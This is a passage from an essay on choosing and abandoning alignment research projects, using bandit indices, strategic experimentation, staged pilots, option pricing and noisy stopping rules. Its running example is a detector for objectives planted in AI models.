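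Weitzman notes in a footnote that his discount factor can also represent the chance that trying an option causes an accident that wipes out the rewards and ends the search. If the new design had a 20% chance of causing such an accident, its reservation value would fall from 20 to 7.8. She should then adapt the old tool and not try the new design.

His rule also assumes that she finishes and tests a tool before using it, but a developer in a hurry might deploy one untested. Beyhaghi and Cai report that if this is allowed, finding the best plan is computationally hard in general. But a developer who decides in advance which tools she would test can always get at least 80% of the best possible value.

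### Where the conditions fail

The proof of the Gittins rule requires that the projects be independent and stay unchanged while idle, and that the researcher work on one at a time, be able to leave and resume them freely, and have a constant discount rate. Alignment projects often violate several of these conditions. The researcher also has to know the probabilities, which raises problems of its own.

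Independence means that a result on one project doesn't change her estimate of the others' chances. Suppose she has time for two attempts of ten months each, and any success is worth 40 months of ordinary work. Two of her ideas are detectors with the same shared assumption as in the earlier table, so each has a 30% chance of working, or 50% if the assumption is true. A third idea is unrelated and has a 35% chance. The unrelated idea is the best when each is judged separately. If she starts with it and then tries a detector, she gains 6 months on average, after subtracting the time spent. She gains 7.8 if she starts with a detector, because she can use the result to choose her second attempt. If the detector works, the other detector's chance rises to 50% and she should try it next; otherwise she should try the unrelated idea.

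Weitzman thought it plausible that a searcher should open a box early if its contents reveal a lot about the others, but he saw no simple rule for this outside the most elementary cases. According to later work by Beyhaghi and Cai, if the correlations can take any form, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a fixed fraction of what the best predetermined order would gain. A researcher with only a few projects can still write out the possible sequences and compare them, as in the example, and this is probably the best replacement for the index when several methods share a doubtful assumption.

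Idle projects also change. Another group may publish first, or a new model may make the method easier to test. Suppose the colleague whose mathematics she needs for the proof leaves in three months, and she can't continue it without him. The indices still put the detector first. If she follows them, she spends two months on the detector, has only one left for the proof, and gains a total of about 1.2 months. If she spends all three months on the proof and then turns to the detector, which can wait, she gains about 1.6 months.

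Mathematicians call projects of this kind restless bandits. Peter Whittle proposed an index for them in 1988. A project's index is the monthly payment for leaving it idle that would make the researcher indifferent between working on it and not. This is the same as the Gittins index if idle projects don't change, but in general it is a rule of thumb. In the example, the researcher would need 1.25 a month to leave the proof idle and 1.5 to leave the detector idle, so Whittle's index also wrongly puts the detector first.

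Some special cases still have an exact index rule. *Two-Armed Restless Bandits with Imperfect Information* (Fryer and Harms, 2013) studies a choice between a safe option and a risky one whose expected return rises with use and falls with neglect, as a skill might. The best strategy is a stopping rule with an index of the same form as Gittins's.

Switching between projects usually takes extra work. A researcher who returns to a project after a month has to remember how her code works and why she ran the last experiment. Banks and Sundaram (1994), in *Switching Costs and the Gittins Index*, showed that index rules are no longer optimal in general when there are switching costs. *A Faster Index Algorithm and a Computational Study for Bandits with Switching* describes a partial replacement, in which each project has a continuation index (its ordinary Gittins index) and a separate switching index.

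A project's switching index is lower if it includes the time needed to take up the project. Suppose the researcher would need a week to move to the proof. Without discounting, the index of the idle proof would then be 1.15 instead of 1.25, and she would stay with the detector for 2.9 months instead of 2. The 15% to 85% split would also no longer be worthwhile. At a discount rate of 1% a month, it gains her only an hour or two over finishing with the detector before starting the proof, and she would lose more than that in her first switch.

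A project may also have upkeep costs while nobody works on it. *Keeping Your Options Open* (Forand, 2015) gives the examples of specialised equipment, skilled staff's salaries and the psychological burden of unfinished work on academics. An alignment group might have to pay for reserved computing time or update its code for each new model. In Forand's model, two projects have the same reward and success rate. Without upkeep costs, the decision-maker should work on the project more likely to be feasible, or divide her time equally if both are equally likely. If upkeep costs are positive but not too high, it can be better to start with the less likely project, give it a last chance, and discard it for good if it fails.

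Forand's example has three trials. A success is worth 100, a trial costs 6, and keeping an idle project costs 1.5 per period. A feasible project succeeds in 40% of trials, and the stronger project has a 45% chance of being feasible. If the weaker project has a 32.5% chance of being feasible, trying it once and then discarding it gives an expected gain of 21.1. Discarding it at once gives about 20.1, and so does keeping it in reserve until the stronger project has failed twice. Forand points out that an outside observer could mistake trying the weaker project for clinging to a failing one, when the researcher is finding out whether she can stop paying to keep it.

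The proof also assumes that she works on only one project at a time. This fits a single researcher fairly well, since she can think about only one thing at once even while an experiment is running. It does not fit a laboratory, where several people work at the same time. A director with three people could assign them to the three projects with the highest indices, which is reasonable but not always best.

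Francetich solves one such case, in which exactly one of two projects can succeed. His examples include a theorist who tries to prove a conjecture and can pay an assistant to look for a counterexample. If the work is cheap enough or the theorist is patient enough, she should start with only the project more likely to succeed, unless she is very unsure which one that is. After enough time without success, she should add the other project while continuing the first. If the work is expensive and she is impatient, she should never pursue both at once. She should work on one only if she is confident enough in it, and eventually give up if it hasn't succeeded.

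Finally, a constant discount rate does not allow for the deadlines that many alignment projects have. Niño-Mora's *A Marginal Productivity Index Policy for the Finite-Horizon Multiarmed Bandit Problem* treats a bandit with a fixed end date as a restless one, because the time left for an idle project keeps shrinking, and constructs an index that depends on the time left.

Scully and Terenin argue that the index is still useful in many problems where the theorem fails. They point to good results in choosing which experiments to run when each is expensive, and in scheduling computer jobs. Both applications differ greatly from alignment research, but for a handful of unrelated projects p·λ·R takes a minute to work out and is a sensible starting point. She can then check whether a shared assumption, a departing colleague or switching costs would change the order.

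### Several researchers on the same question

Researchers who see each other's results tend to do too little work on a risky question, because each can leave it to the others.

For the detector that would lead to a steady series of results worth 5 a month, with a discount rate of 5%, a lone researcher in the model of Keller and colleagues should continue until her belief has fallen from 30% to 6.7%, which takes 14.3 months. Ten cooperating researchers should continue until their belief reaches 1%, because a breakthrough would show all ten where to work. That takes 30 months of work in total, or 3 months each. In the symmetric equilibrium they stop at 6.7%, like a lone researcher, so together they do about half the work that would be best for the group.

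In this example, the hope that good results would bring her colleagues in doesn't make a researcher go on longer. Only a breakthrough would bring them in, and after a breakthrough she already knows that the method works and has nothing to learn from them. Keller and colleagues contrast this with an earlier model by Bolton and Harris (1999), in which results are noisy and arrive gradually, and the hope of encouraging others does make people continue for longer. Alignment evidence also mostly arrives gradually, so the shortfall may be smaller than in the example.

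The researchers can also do better by taking turns. Keller and colleagues find that researchers who keep alternating, with ever smaller contributions, can get close to the ideal total amount of work, but too slowly. Differences in ability don't remove the problem. *Strategic experimentation with asymmetric players* (Das, Klein and Schmid, 2019) models two players with different technologies for exploring the risky option. All the equilibria in which the players act only on their current beliefs have the same total amount of experimentation and differ only in how quickly the players learn the answer.

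Hörner et al. (2019), in *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games*, drop the restriction to current beliefs and show that fully efficient equilibria then exist whenever the players' payoffs include continuous random noise. Colleagues who notice and respond when one of them stops contributing may therefore not need much outside help to do enough work.

Keeping failures secret has the opposite effect. If ten groups hid their failures and each continued to 6.7%, they would spend 143 months of work in total on an infeasible detector, almost five times as much as they should spend on it together.

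## Testing the doubtful parts first and paying in stages

So far the detector has been a single task that either succeeds or stays unfinished. Most projects have several parts that must all work, and the researcher can often choose which to try first. She can also commit to a small first stage and decide about the rest after seeing the result.

### Which part to try first

In *Research as a stochastic decision process*, Steinhardt (2018) describes how he used to finish the easy parts of a project first, then reach the hard part and meet an obstacle that forced him to scrap the whole plan. Starting with the hardest part isn't always right either, since "hard" can mean either slow or likely to fail. A long calculation of a familiar kind is slow but will probably work. If a researcher does it first and a quick, untried step then fails, she has wasted days.

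Steinhardt's rule is to order the parts by how much information they give per unit of time. His two ways of measuring this can rank the parts differently. In his example, an easy task takes 30 minutes and has a 90% chance of success, while a hard task takes 4 hours and has a 40% chance.

One measure is the expected time saved. Starting with the easy task saves an average of 0.1 × 240 = 24 minutes, because she can skip the hard task if the easy one fails. Starting with the hard task saves an average of 0.6 × 30 = 18 minutes. She should therefore start with the easy task, though the difference is only 6 minutes. If the hard task took 2 hours, or the easy one had a 95% chance of success, she should start with the hard one.

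The other measure is the failure rate. Here Steinhardt assumes that a failure can come to light at any moment during a task, with the same chance in every minute. If r is that rate, a task of length t succeeds with probability e^(−rt), so

failure rate = −ln(success probability) / time.

This comes to 0.21 per hour for the easy task and 0.23 for the hard one, so now she should start with the hard task.

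The answers differ because they assume she learns of a failure at different times. If failures show only at the end, the hard task takes 240 minutes whether it works or not. If they can show at any moment, the hard task takes 157 minutes on average, because most attempts end early. The easy task rarely fails, so its average only drops from 30 minutes to 28.5. The order of the tasks hardly matters in this example, since the better order saves 6 minutes under one assumption and just over one minute under the other. But for longer tasks she should consider how soon a failure would show. An attempted proof may break down on the first afternoon, whereas a training run may have to finish before she can tell whether it worked.

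With more than two tasks, Steinhardt considers the time-saved method impractical because it requires comparing every possible order. *Sequential testing problem* (2025), a review of research on finding out at the lowest cost whether a system works, gives a shortcut for a system whose components must all work, which is to test them in increasing order of cost divided by probability of failure. The rule follows from comparing two neighbouring tasks, A and B. If A goes first, the expected time is A's time plus A's chance of success multiplied by B's time. If B goes first, the roles are reversed. The first total is smaller when A's time divided by its chance of failure is smaller than B's. Swapping two neighbours doesn't affect the expected time spent on the other tasks, so the comparison works in a list of any length.

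Suppose the researcher can split the detector into four parts. The parts' chances of success multiply to her original 30%, and their times add up to 8 months.

| Part | Months | Chance of success | Chance of failure divided by months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find any trace of a planted objective in one small model | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Tell such a trace apart from the model's ordinary habits | 2 | 70% | 15% |
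| Make the method fast enough for large models | 2 | 90% | 5% |
| Build a full set of test models | 3 | 95% | 1.7% |

Ranking the parts by failure rate gives the same order. If she stops at the first failure, she spends an average of 3.6 months working down the table, or 7.2 months working up it from the easiest part to the hardest. Her chance of success is 30% in either order, so with R at 40 her expected net gain is 8.3 months working down and 4.8 months working up.

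Both figures are far above the 1.0 month that the detector was worth when success was the only result she could observe and she had to infer infeasibility from months without it. Here, an infeasible detector fails visibly at one of its parts, and about 71% of infeasible detectors do so within the first month.

She doesn't need precise estimates for this. Steinhardt sorts success probabilities into rough classes, and reports that with practice his time estimates are off by about 30% on average. Each part in the table has a ratio about three times that of the next, so errors of that size would not change the order. He guesses from his own experience that sorting by failure rate will make people two to three times as efficient, and the saving in this example is of the same size.

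Often she can't choose the order freely, because one part needs the output of another, as training a model needs a dataset. Steinhardt recommends trying a quick, rough version of every part before completing any of them. He would download a few thousand examples and look at some by hand before building the full dataset. He also recommends cheating on one part to find out how well the rest could work. The researcher could give her detector the planted objective's location in the model. If it still can't read the objective, she needn't spend months getting it to find that location. He warns that cheating is less useful on a part that is the main source of doubt.

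A failed experiment often rules out only one version of an idea, whereas the argument so far assumes that it settles the matter. If an idea has three steps and there are ten ways to do each, a researcher who can test each step separately has 30 options to try. If she gets a signal only when all three steps are right, she has 1,000 combinations to try. Steinhardt therefore asks why an attempt failed and looks for an argument that would rule out the whole approach. Without such an argument, the researcher may learn little more from a failed attempt at one part than from another month without results.

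### A short test when failure is silent

Waiting for a lack of success to settle the question takes a long time. If the researcher's belief had started at 40%, it would take about 14 months without success to fall to 10%, because her odds would have to fall by a factor of six and they halve only every five and a half months.

A short test can do the same in two weeks. Suppose she makes a tiny model with a planted objective, small enough for her to check everything the method reports. The method has a 90% chance of passing if the detector is feasible and a 40% chance if it is infeasible. The test is far from perfect, but a failure is six times as likely if the detector is infeasible. A failure would therefore lower her probability that the detector is feasible from 40% to 10%, and a pass would raise it to 60%.

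In the running example, her belief starts at 30%. A pass would raise it to 49%, and she should then work on the detector for up to 10.8 months. A failure would lower it to 6.7%, and she should quit. The table compares three plans, with the two weeks counted as half a month of work.

| Plan | Expected net gain (months) |
|---|---|
| Work for up to 4.3 months, no test | 1.0 |
| Work for up to 4.3 months, then test before quitting | 1.5 |
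| Test first | 2.9 |

Testing first nearly triples the value of the project, and it would still beat never testing if the test took more than two months. Testing at month 4.3 helps less, because she has already spent months that failing the test at the start would have saved her, and because she only gets that far if the detector hasn't yet succeeded. But it is still better than quitting without testing. Her belief is 20% by then, and a pass would raise it to 36%, enough to justify another six and a half months.

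In *Learning While Experimenting*, Damiano, Li and Suen (2020) study someone who can pause a risky project to test directly whether it is feasible. Someone who is still optimistic looks for evidence that the project is futile, to avoid wasting work, while someone who is pessimistic looks for evidence that it is feasible, as a last effort before giving up. The two-week test can serve either purpose, but in practice the two purposes often need different tests. At the start, the researcher might look for a reason why no such detector could work. Before quitting, she might try the method on the easiest case she can construct, where a success would be hard to explain away.

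### Paying for a pilot first

Some tests are large enough to count as projects themselves. Suppose a pilot study takes 3 months and has a 25% chance of passing. The main stage takes another 24 months. It has a 60% chance of earning a reward of 80 if the pilot passed, and no chance if the pilot failed.

If the researcher had to commit to both stages at the start, she would spend 27 months for a 15% chance of a reward worth 80 months. The expected reward is 12 months, so she would lose 15 months on average. If she can stop after the pilot, she spends 3 months on it and continues to the main stage only a quarter of the time, when the expected net gain from that stage is 0.6 × 80 − 24 = 24 months. Her overall expected gain is then 0.25 × 24 − 3 = 3 months.

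The difference of 18 months is the value of being able to stop, since in three cases out of four she saves the 24 months of the main stage. The pilot gives her a real option on that stage and is worth running if it takes less than 6 months. With the original durations and rewards, she should run the pilot even if its chance of passing is much lower, as long as it is above 12.5%.

But she has to be willing to stop. Each time she carries on after a failed pilot, perhaps because the result was "nearly there", she loses 24 months. If she does this after more than one failed pilot in six, the plan loses time on average and she would have done better not to start. If she can redefine the goal after seeing the result, she probably doesn't have a real option to stop. It therefore makes sense to write down in advance what counts as a pass and, if possible, to let somebody else judge the result.

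More opportunities to stop make the plan more valuable. Suppose that half of the failures in the main stage would be visible after 8 months. If the pilot passed, she would then have a 20% chance of saving the remaining 16 months, which raises the value of the whole plan from 3 months to 3.8. Brandão, Dyer and Fernandes (2015), in *The Valuation of R&D Projects with on Option to Expand*, criticise an earlier model for letting a firm abandon a project only at the end of a stage, so that what it learns halfway through cannot save any of that stage's cost. In their own model, the firm can abandon the project at any time.

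A pilot doesn't have to end on a fixed date either. In Kwon and Lippman's model, where results keep arriving, the firm should expand when its belief reaches an upper threshold, abandon the project when its belief reaches a lower one, and continue the pilot in between. The upper threshold is higher than the belief at which expansion first becomes profitable. If the researcher gives the main stage a 35% chance of success, starting it now is worth 0.35 × 80 − 24 = 4 months. Suppose one more month of piloting would move that chance to either 70% or zero, with equal probability. The extra month raises her expected gain to 0.5 × (0.7 × 80 − 24) − 1 = 15 months, so she should wait for the result even though starting now already has a positive expected gain.

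### Funding under continual review

A project with many small stages would need a very large decision tree. *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects* (Roberts and Weitzman, 1981) gives a formula that covers many such projects. In its model, the funder pays as the work proceeds, receives the benefit only if the project is completed, and can stop at any time. Each step reveals something about the benefit, so the funder revises the estimate up or down.

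The rule uses three numbers: the expected cost of the remaining work (C), the current estimate of the benefit (m), and the standard deviation of that estimate (σ), which measures how far off it could be. If Y is a normally distributed quantity with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the funder should continue as long as

C ≤ E[Y | Y ≥ m],

where the right-hand side is the average of Y over the cases in which it is at least m. It is easier to use as a table of the smallest expected benefit that justifies continuing. The figures below follow from the formula, and the last column applies them to a project with 12 months of work remaining.

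| σ as a multiple of remaining cost | Smallest expected benefit, as a multiple of remaining cost | With 12 months remaining |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 1.00 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 9.4 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 3.6 |
| 1.25 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −0.32 | −3.9 |
| 2 | −1.04 | −12.4 |

When the benefit is almost certain, it must cover the remaining cost to justify continuing. As uncertainty grows, the expected benefit needed to justify continuing falls, and once σ is more than about 1.25 times the remaining cost, the funder should continue even if the expected benefit is negative. A completed detector could do net harm, for instance by leading developers to trust models they should not. In the model, the funder would foresee that harm and stop before it occurred, so her spending buys the chance that the estimate rises.

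Suppose the detector needs another 12 months, its expected benefit is 6 months and σ is 18. Committing to finish it would lose 6 months on average. If the team reviews it continually and can stop at any point, it is worth starting, with an expected gain of 1.8 months. Roberts and Weitzman compare such a project to a seismic test before drilling for oil. The expected value of the field may be negative, but the test costs little and the company will drill only if the result is good.

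The formula makes the strong assumptions that the benefit follows a normal distribution and that σ shrinks in proportion to the remaining cost. When half the expected cost remains, σ has also halved, so three quarters of the original variance is gone. The funder therefore learns more in the first half of the project than in the second.

In some projects, inexpensive tests remove much of the uncertainty. Roberts and Weitzman give the example of a new aircraft, whose designers can test small models in a wind tunnel. If uncertainty falls faster than the remaining cost, the funder should be lenient at the start and strict near the end. If it falls more slowly, she should be strict at the start, and a large project must promise a benefit close to its full expected cost to be worth starting. A detector whose only convincing test is a final trial on a large model would belong to this second group.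 Its funder would learn little until she had paid for nearly everything, so being able to stop along the way would hardly help her.

Roberts and Weitzman conclude that a funder who can choose the order of the stages should begin with those that give the most information per unit of expected cost, which is also Steinhardt's rule. But they measure information by how much a stage could change the estimated benefit, in either direction. In Steinhardt's method, a part that is certain to work can wait until last. Roberts and Weitzman's reasoning could put that part near the front if its result could show whether the detector is worth 100 months or only 20, since a low value might make the remaining parts not worth attempting.

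Their formula also assumes that beliefs change gradually, so it excludes sudden breakthroughs, which they suggest calling "Eureka". The original version of the detector is such a project, because it produces no news before it succeeds. Continual review doesn't lower its threshold below 20%, because nothing short of success could make the researcher more optimistic. A funder should therefore ask what encouraging result could arrive in the next few months. If none could, uncertainty about the project doesn't justify accepting a low expected benefit.

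The rule changes again when the funder could take the benefit without finishing the research. In Roberts and Weitzman's example, a planner must build either a coal or a nuclear power station and can pay for more research before choosing. The planner should stop researching as soon as one option is far enough ahead, and the required lead is the same for both. If the two look equally good, more research is always worthwhile in the model, however expensive it is. This holds only if the planner can buy research in arbitrarily small amounts. A company choosing between two monitoring tools that look equally good might have to pay for a whole study, and if the tools can't differ much, it would do better to pick one at random.

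### What only work can reveal, and what time will reveal

In Roberts and Weitzman's model, uncertainty about costs has no effect on the decision, because past costs give no information about future ones. In real projects, overruns often do give such information. Pindyck (1993), in *Investments of uncertain cost*, distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty about a project's cost. Technical uncertainty is about how much time, effort and material the project will need, and only working on the project can resolve it. Input cost uncertainty is about the prices and quantities of labour and materials, and depends on events outside the firm.

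These call for opposite responses, as two small examples show. In the first, the detector is worth 40 months and will take either 20 or 70 months, with equal chances. The average is 45, so committing to finish it loses 5 months on average. But after 5 months of work, the researcher would know which it is. If it is 20, she would finish in another 15 months, for a gain of 25. Otherwise she would stop. Starting is therefore worth 0.5 × 25 − 5 = 7.5 months. Waiting would reveal nothing, so she has no reason to delay.

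In the second example, the method is ready and the project needs only computing time. Buying that time today would cost the equivalent of 30 months, and in a year it will cost either 15 or 45, with equal chances. If she starts now, she gains the equivalent of 10 months. If she waits a year and buys only at the low price, she gains 25 half the time, or 12.5 on average. Waiting is better at a discount rate of 1% a month, which reduces the 12.5 to 11.1, but not at 2%, which reduces it to 9.8.

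To tell which case she is in, the researcher can ask whether she would know the answer in a year if she did no work on the project. She would know the price of computing time, but not whether her own method can read a hidden objective, unless another group happened to test it. Waiting is therefore a good way to resolve doubts about the price but a poor way to resolve doubts about the method.

Many delays come partly from bad luck and partly from the problem being harder than expected. If a stage takes twice as long as planned because a supplier was late, the researcher has learned little about the next stage. If it took twice as long because the problem was harder than she thought, the next stage will probably be harder too. In Brandão and colleagues' model, a delay in one stage raises the expected cost of the next before it begins. A researcher who treats each overrun as bad luck and leaves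 the rest of her schedule unchanged will stop too late.

### Why option-pricing formulas seldom fit

A pilot is an option, but the standard formulas for pricing options on shares usually don't give its value. A small example shows why.

Suppose a share costs 100 today and will be worth either 120 or 80 in a month. An option to buy the share for 100 at that time will then be worth either 20 or nothing. An investor could get the same result by buying half a share for 50, using 10 of her own money and borrowing the other 40, at no interest for simplicity. If the share rises, her half is worth 60, and she has 20 after repaying the loan. If it falls, her half is worth 40, and repaying the loan leaves her with nothing. The option must therefore also cost 10, because otherwise somebody could buy the cheaper of the two, sell the more expensive one, and make a profit without risk.

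The calculation did not use the probability that the share would rise, so even investors who completely disagree about that probability can agree on the option's price. The Black–Scholes formula extends the same reasoning to a share price that moves continuously, and it requires a tradable asset whose value moves with the option's.

No traded asset tracks whether planted objectives leave a readable trace. Without one, the argument about riskless profit does not apply, and the researcher mainly needs the probability of success, which the formula leaves out. She could still invent a price and a volatility for her project and put them into the formula. The result would look precise, but no trader would correct it if it were wrong. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Calculated Risk* says that few companies use the technique in product development partly because markets offer only incomplete protection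 against risks specific to a single project. It also mentions organisational obstacles and lack of information.

A decision tree needs no traded equivalent. The researcher draws each decision and uncertain result in order and gives each result her own probability. She then works backwards from the end, choosing the best action at every decision. The calculation for the pilot was a small decision tree. James Smith and Robert Nau showed in *Valuing Risky Projects* (1995) that decision trees and option pricing give consistent answers when an analyst applies both correctly. For projects with both tradable and untradable risks, they combine the methods, using market prices for the tradable risks and the decision-maker's own probabilities and attitude to risk for the rest. An alignment project has few tradable risks, so option pricing adds little to the analysis.

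Finance is still useful for choosing a discount rate. Brandão and colleagues treat technical risks as unrelated to the market, so they add no risk premium to the discount rate for them. They reserve the higher rate for the finished product's revenue, which depends on market demand. A funder who raises the discount rate because a project will probably fail counts the failure twice, since the tree already contains its probability. This can reverse the decision. If one person carries out the pilot and then the main stage, the reward comes after 27 months. At a discount rate of 1% a month, the plan is worth 1.0 month rather than 3, and at 2% it is worth −0.4. A real chance that the result comes too late would justify using 2%, unlike a low chance of success.

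### When more variability makes an option worth less

Arnd Huchzermeier and Christoph Loch showed in *Project Management Under Risk* (2001) that more variability in research and development can reduce the value of being able to change course, if managers learn the outcome only after making all their decisions. The riskiest research is therefore not always the best to start, although people sometimes conclude that it is from the way share options work. The owner of a share option benefits when the share price becomes more variable, because she gains from a large rise and can ignore a large fall.

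The pilot shows both effects. Without extra variability, the main stage has an expected reward of 48 after a pass. Suppose a pass also revealed how useful the detector would be, making the expected reward either 88 or 8 with equal probability. The average is still 48, but the researcher would now skip the main stage if the figure were 8, which raises the plan's value from 3 months to 5.

Now suppose the extra variability comes after the main stage instead. Developers will use the detector only if it reaches a certain accuracy on their next model, which differs from the pilot models in ways nobody can foresee. Some detectors that passed the pilot will fall short, and a few that failed it would have been good enough. Say the chance of success after a pass drops from 60% to 50%, and the chance after a failed pilot rises from zero to 3.3%. The overall chance of success is still 15%, and committing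 to both stages still loses 15 months. But the main stage is now worth only 0.5 × 80 − 24 = 16 months after a pass, and it is still not worth starting after a failure. The value of the plan falls from 3 months to 1. If the chance after a pass dropped below 45%, the pilot would no longer be worth running.

An alignment project may have a lot of this late variability, because the model that matters often doesn't exist when the researcher has to decide. She can expose some of it earlier by running the pilot on several models that differ as much as possible. In the last example, a pilot that restored the 60% would be worth up to 2 months of extra work.

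## When the evidence of progress is noisy

A month's work on an alignment project seldom produces either a breakthrough or nothing at all. The detector might find 12 of 20 planted objectives one month and 9 of 20 the next, a difference that chance could easily produce. The researcher has to decide how much of the change is luck, and how bad the results must get before she quits.

### Quitting when results drift

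In 2003 Reade Ryan and Steven Lippman solved a model of this decision. A project's value changes at an average rate H if the project is feasible and L if it is not, where H is positive and L is negative. Both rates are measured after subtracting the value of the ordinary work the researcher gives up. She sees only the running total, X, which also varies randomly, with a standard deviation of σ over one year.

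Suppose H is 1 and L is −1, both in years of ordinary work per year, and the discount rate r is 10% a year. By Bayes' rule, she multiplies her starting odds that the project is feasible, p/(1 − p), by e^(2X/σ²). If she starts at 50% and X reaches −1, her belief falls to 12% if σ is 1, but only to 48% if σ is 5.

She should quit when her belief falls to

p* = (g − 1)(−L) / (gH + (g − 1)(−L)), where g = 1/2 + √(1/4 + 2rσ²/(H − L)²).

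Kwon and Lippman give the same threshold in a different notation and credit it to Ryan and Lippman.

To derive it, start with the value of never quitting, (pH + (1 − p)L)/r. The right to quit adds a further amount, A(p). While she continues, A has to grow at the discount rate on average, and her belief moves randomly at a speed proportional to p(1 − p)(H − L)/σ. Together these give

½((H − L)/σ)² p²(1 − p)² A″ = rA.

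The right to quit must become worthless as p approaches 1, which leaves the solution A = C·p^(1−g)(1 − p)^g. The project's total value and its slope in p must both be zero at the threshold, because otherwise she could gain by quitting slightly earlier or later. These two conditions determine C and give gHp* = (g − 1)(−L)(1 − p*), which rearranges to the formula above.

The table applies the rule to different amounts of noise.

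| σ | Stopping threshold | Average time before she drops an infeasible project, starting at 50% | Feasible projects she drops by mistake, starting at 50% | Average time before she drops an infeasible project, starting at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 1.5 years | 5% | 1.1 years |
| 2 | 12.7% | 3.8 years | 15% | 2.2 years |
| 3 | 20.1% | 6.2 years | 25% | 2.4 years |
| 5 | 29.6% | 10.8 years | 42% | 0.2 years |
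| 10 | 39.1% | 22.2 years | 64% | does not start |

The threshold rises with the noise, so a project deserves less benefit of the doubt when its results are unreliable. Consider a researcher whose belief has fallen to 20%. She expects to lose 0.6 years of ordinary work for each further year on the project, and only what she might learn could justify that loss. If σ is 1, a year that adds 1 to the total would raise her belief from 20% to 65%. If σ is 5, the same year would raise it to only 21%. She should therefore continue if σ is 1 and quit if it is 5.

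As the noise σ grows, the threshold approaches 50%, the belief at which the project breaks even without any learning. When there is almost no noise, the threshold falls toward zero, because a brief observation would show whether the project is worth continuing.

Noise also makes her belief change more slowly, so a higher threshold doesn't always mean quitting sooner. A researcher who starts at 50% takes seven times as long to drop an infeasible project when σ is 5 as when it is 1. One who starts at 30% drops it within about three months when σ is 5, because she is already close to the higher threshold, but stays for more than two years when σ is 3. In Kwon and Lippman's model of a pilot, where the firm can expand as well as quit, the average time to a decision can also rise and then fall as noise increases, although for some projects it keeps rising. They also prove that more noise lowers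 the belief at which the firm should expand, so when results are noisier, the firm should act on weaker evidence, whether it is quitting or expanding.

Staying with a losing project for years can be a correct response to noisy evidence. Elfenbein and Knott (2015), in *Time to exit*, studied US banks between 1984 and 1997 and found that patterns of exit fit models in which firms reasonably delay because they are unsure of their own ability. They also found signs that banks gave bad news too little weight.

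The researcher can often reduce the noise with a larger test set, more training runs or results from another group. Halving σ from 5 to 2.5 raises the value of a project that starts at 50% from 1.5 to 2.7 years of ordinary work. In Kwon and Lippman's model, watching a second project with the same unknown prospects and equally noisy results is equivalent to reducing σ by about 30%. For a σ of 5, this lowers the threshold from 29.6% to 23.3%, so a researcher at 25% should carry on if she can see the other group's results and quit if she can't. Halving the noise takes four such sources, including her own project, and the extra sources help only if their errors are independent.

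The percentages depend on the model treating each month's result as both reward and evidence. That suits a firm, whose monthly profit is both, better than a research project, where the monthly score is usually only evidence and most of the reward comes at the end. The direction of the effect is more reliable, since it also appears in Kwon and Lippman's pilot, where much of the profit can come after expansion. Kwon and Lippman regard the restriction to two possible states as a more serious limit in practice. A detector can also turn out mediocre, and a long run of middling results would fit that better than either extreme.

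A project's prospects may also change while she works on it. Ryan and Lippman (2005), in *Optimal Exit from a Deteriorating Project with Noisy Returns*, study an investment that starts out good and turns bad at a moment nobody observes. A detection method could likewise stop working if developers change how they train models, so a good score from last year is weaker evidence that it works now than the same score from last week. Suppose the researcher was 95% sure a year ago that her method worked, and a change that breaks it has a constant hazard of 0.3 a year. Without new results, her belief should now be about 70%.

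### A pilot that misleads

A pilot loses its value more abruptly. In the staged example, one project in four was sound, meaning that its 24-month main stage had a 60% chance of earning a reward of 80 rather than none. A 3-month pilot always identified the sound projects.

Now suppose the pilot passes 80% of sound projects and 30% of unsound ones. Out of 1,000 projects, 200 of the 250 sound ones pass, and so do 225 of the 750 unsound ones, which means only 47% of the projects that pass are sound. After a pass, the main stage has a 28% chance of success and an expected reward of 22.6 months. It takes 24 months, so she would lose about 1.4 months on average by starting it. After a failed pilot, the chance that the project is sound is below 9%, and she would lose far more by continuing.

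She should therefore skip the main stage whatever the pilot shows, so the pilot is worthless because it cannot change her decision. If she ran it anyway and believed every pass, she would lose 3.6 months on average.

This pilot gives the right verdict 72.5% of the time. Rejecting every project unseen would be right 75% of the time, because unsound projects are three times as common as sound ones. At that ratio, even a moderate false-pass rate lets through more unsound projects than sound ones.

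The main stage gains 24 months on average if the project is sound and loses 24 if it is unsound. If the pilot passes a share a of sound projects and a share b of unsound ones, and she acts on the result, the plan is worth

0.25 × 24a − 0.75 × 24b − 3 = 6a − 18b − 3 months.

Cutting false passes by ten percentage points is therefore worth 1.8 months, while passing ten points more of the sound projects is worth only 0.6, so she would do better to make the pilot strict. If it passes 80% of sound projects, it is worth running only if it passes fewer than 10% of unsound ones. A pilot that passed 60% of sound projects and 2% of unsound ones would still be just worth running, even though it would turn away 40% of the sound projects.

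She could also require two passes in a row. If the errors of the two runs are independent, 64% of sound projects and 9% of unsound ones would get through. That would be worth the effort if each run took less than about a month and a half. But if unsound projects pass because of something in the pilot's design, most that pass the first run will also pass the second.

### Learning from a failed implementation

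Researchers usually test an approach by building one version of it, with one set of training settings and one model. Suppose a researcher gives an approach a 40% chance of working in principle. Even if it does work, her first implementation has a 70% chance of failing, because she could get many details wrong. If the approach doesn't work, the implementation has a 95% chance of failing and a 5% chance of looking good by luck.

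The implementation fails. The chance that the approach works and she saw a failure was 0.4 × 0.7 = 28%, and the chance that it doesn't work and she saw a failure was 0.6 × 0.95 = 57%. Her belief should fall from 40% to 28/85, or 33%. If further implementations failed independently with the same chances, it would fall to 27%, then 21%, then 16%. With the detector's stopping threshold of 20%, she would need four such failures before dropping the approach. If the four implementations shared a bug, their failures would provide little more evidence than one failure.

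In Steinhardt's view, a researcher learns little from a failed attempt until she knows what caused it. Suppose the 70% and 95% failure rates both include a 60% chance of a fault, such as a bug or a bad learning rate, that would sink any approach. Without such a fault, an approach that works would fail 25% of the time and one that doesn't would fail 87.5% of the time. If she looks for a fault and finds one, her belief that the approach works should return to 40%, since the experiment never tested it, and she should repair the experiment and repeat it. If she can rule out a fault, her belief should fall to 16%, and she should quit. If she left her belief at 33% without looking for a cause, she would carry on in both cases.

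In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe the same problem in automated research. An evolutionary search, which keeps and modifies ideas according to their scores, might abandon a whole direction because training became unstable in one run. An AI agent that reads the training logs can fix the settings and try again. They base this comparison on patterns in their development runs, which they did not confirm at full scale.

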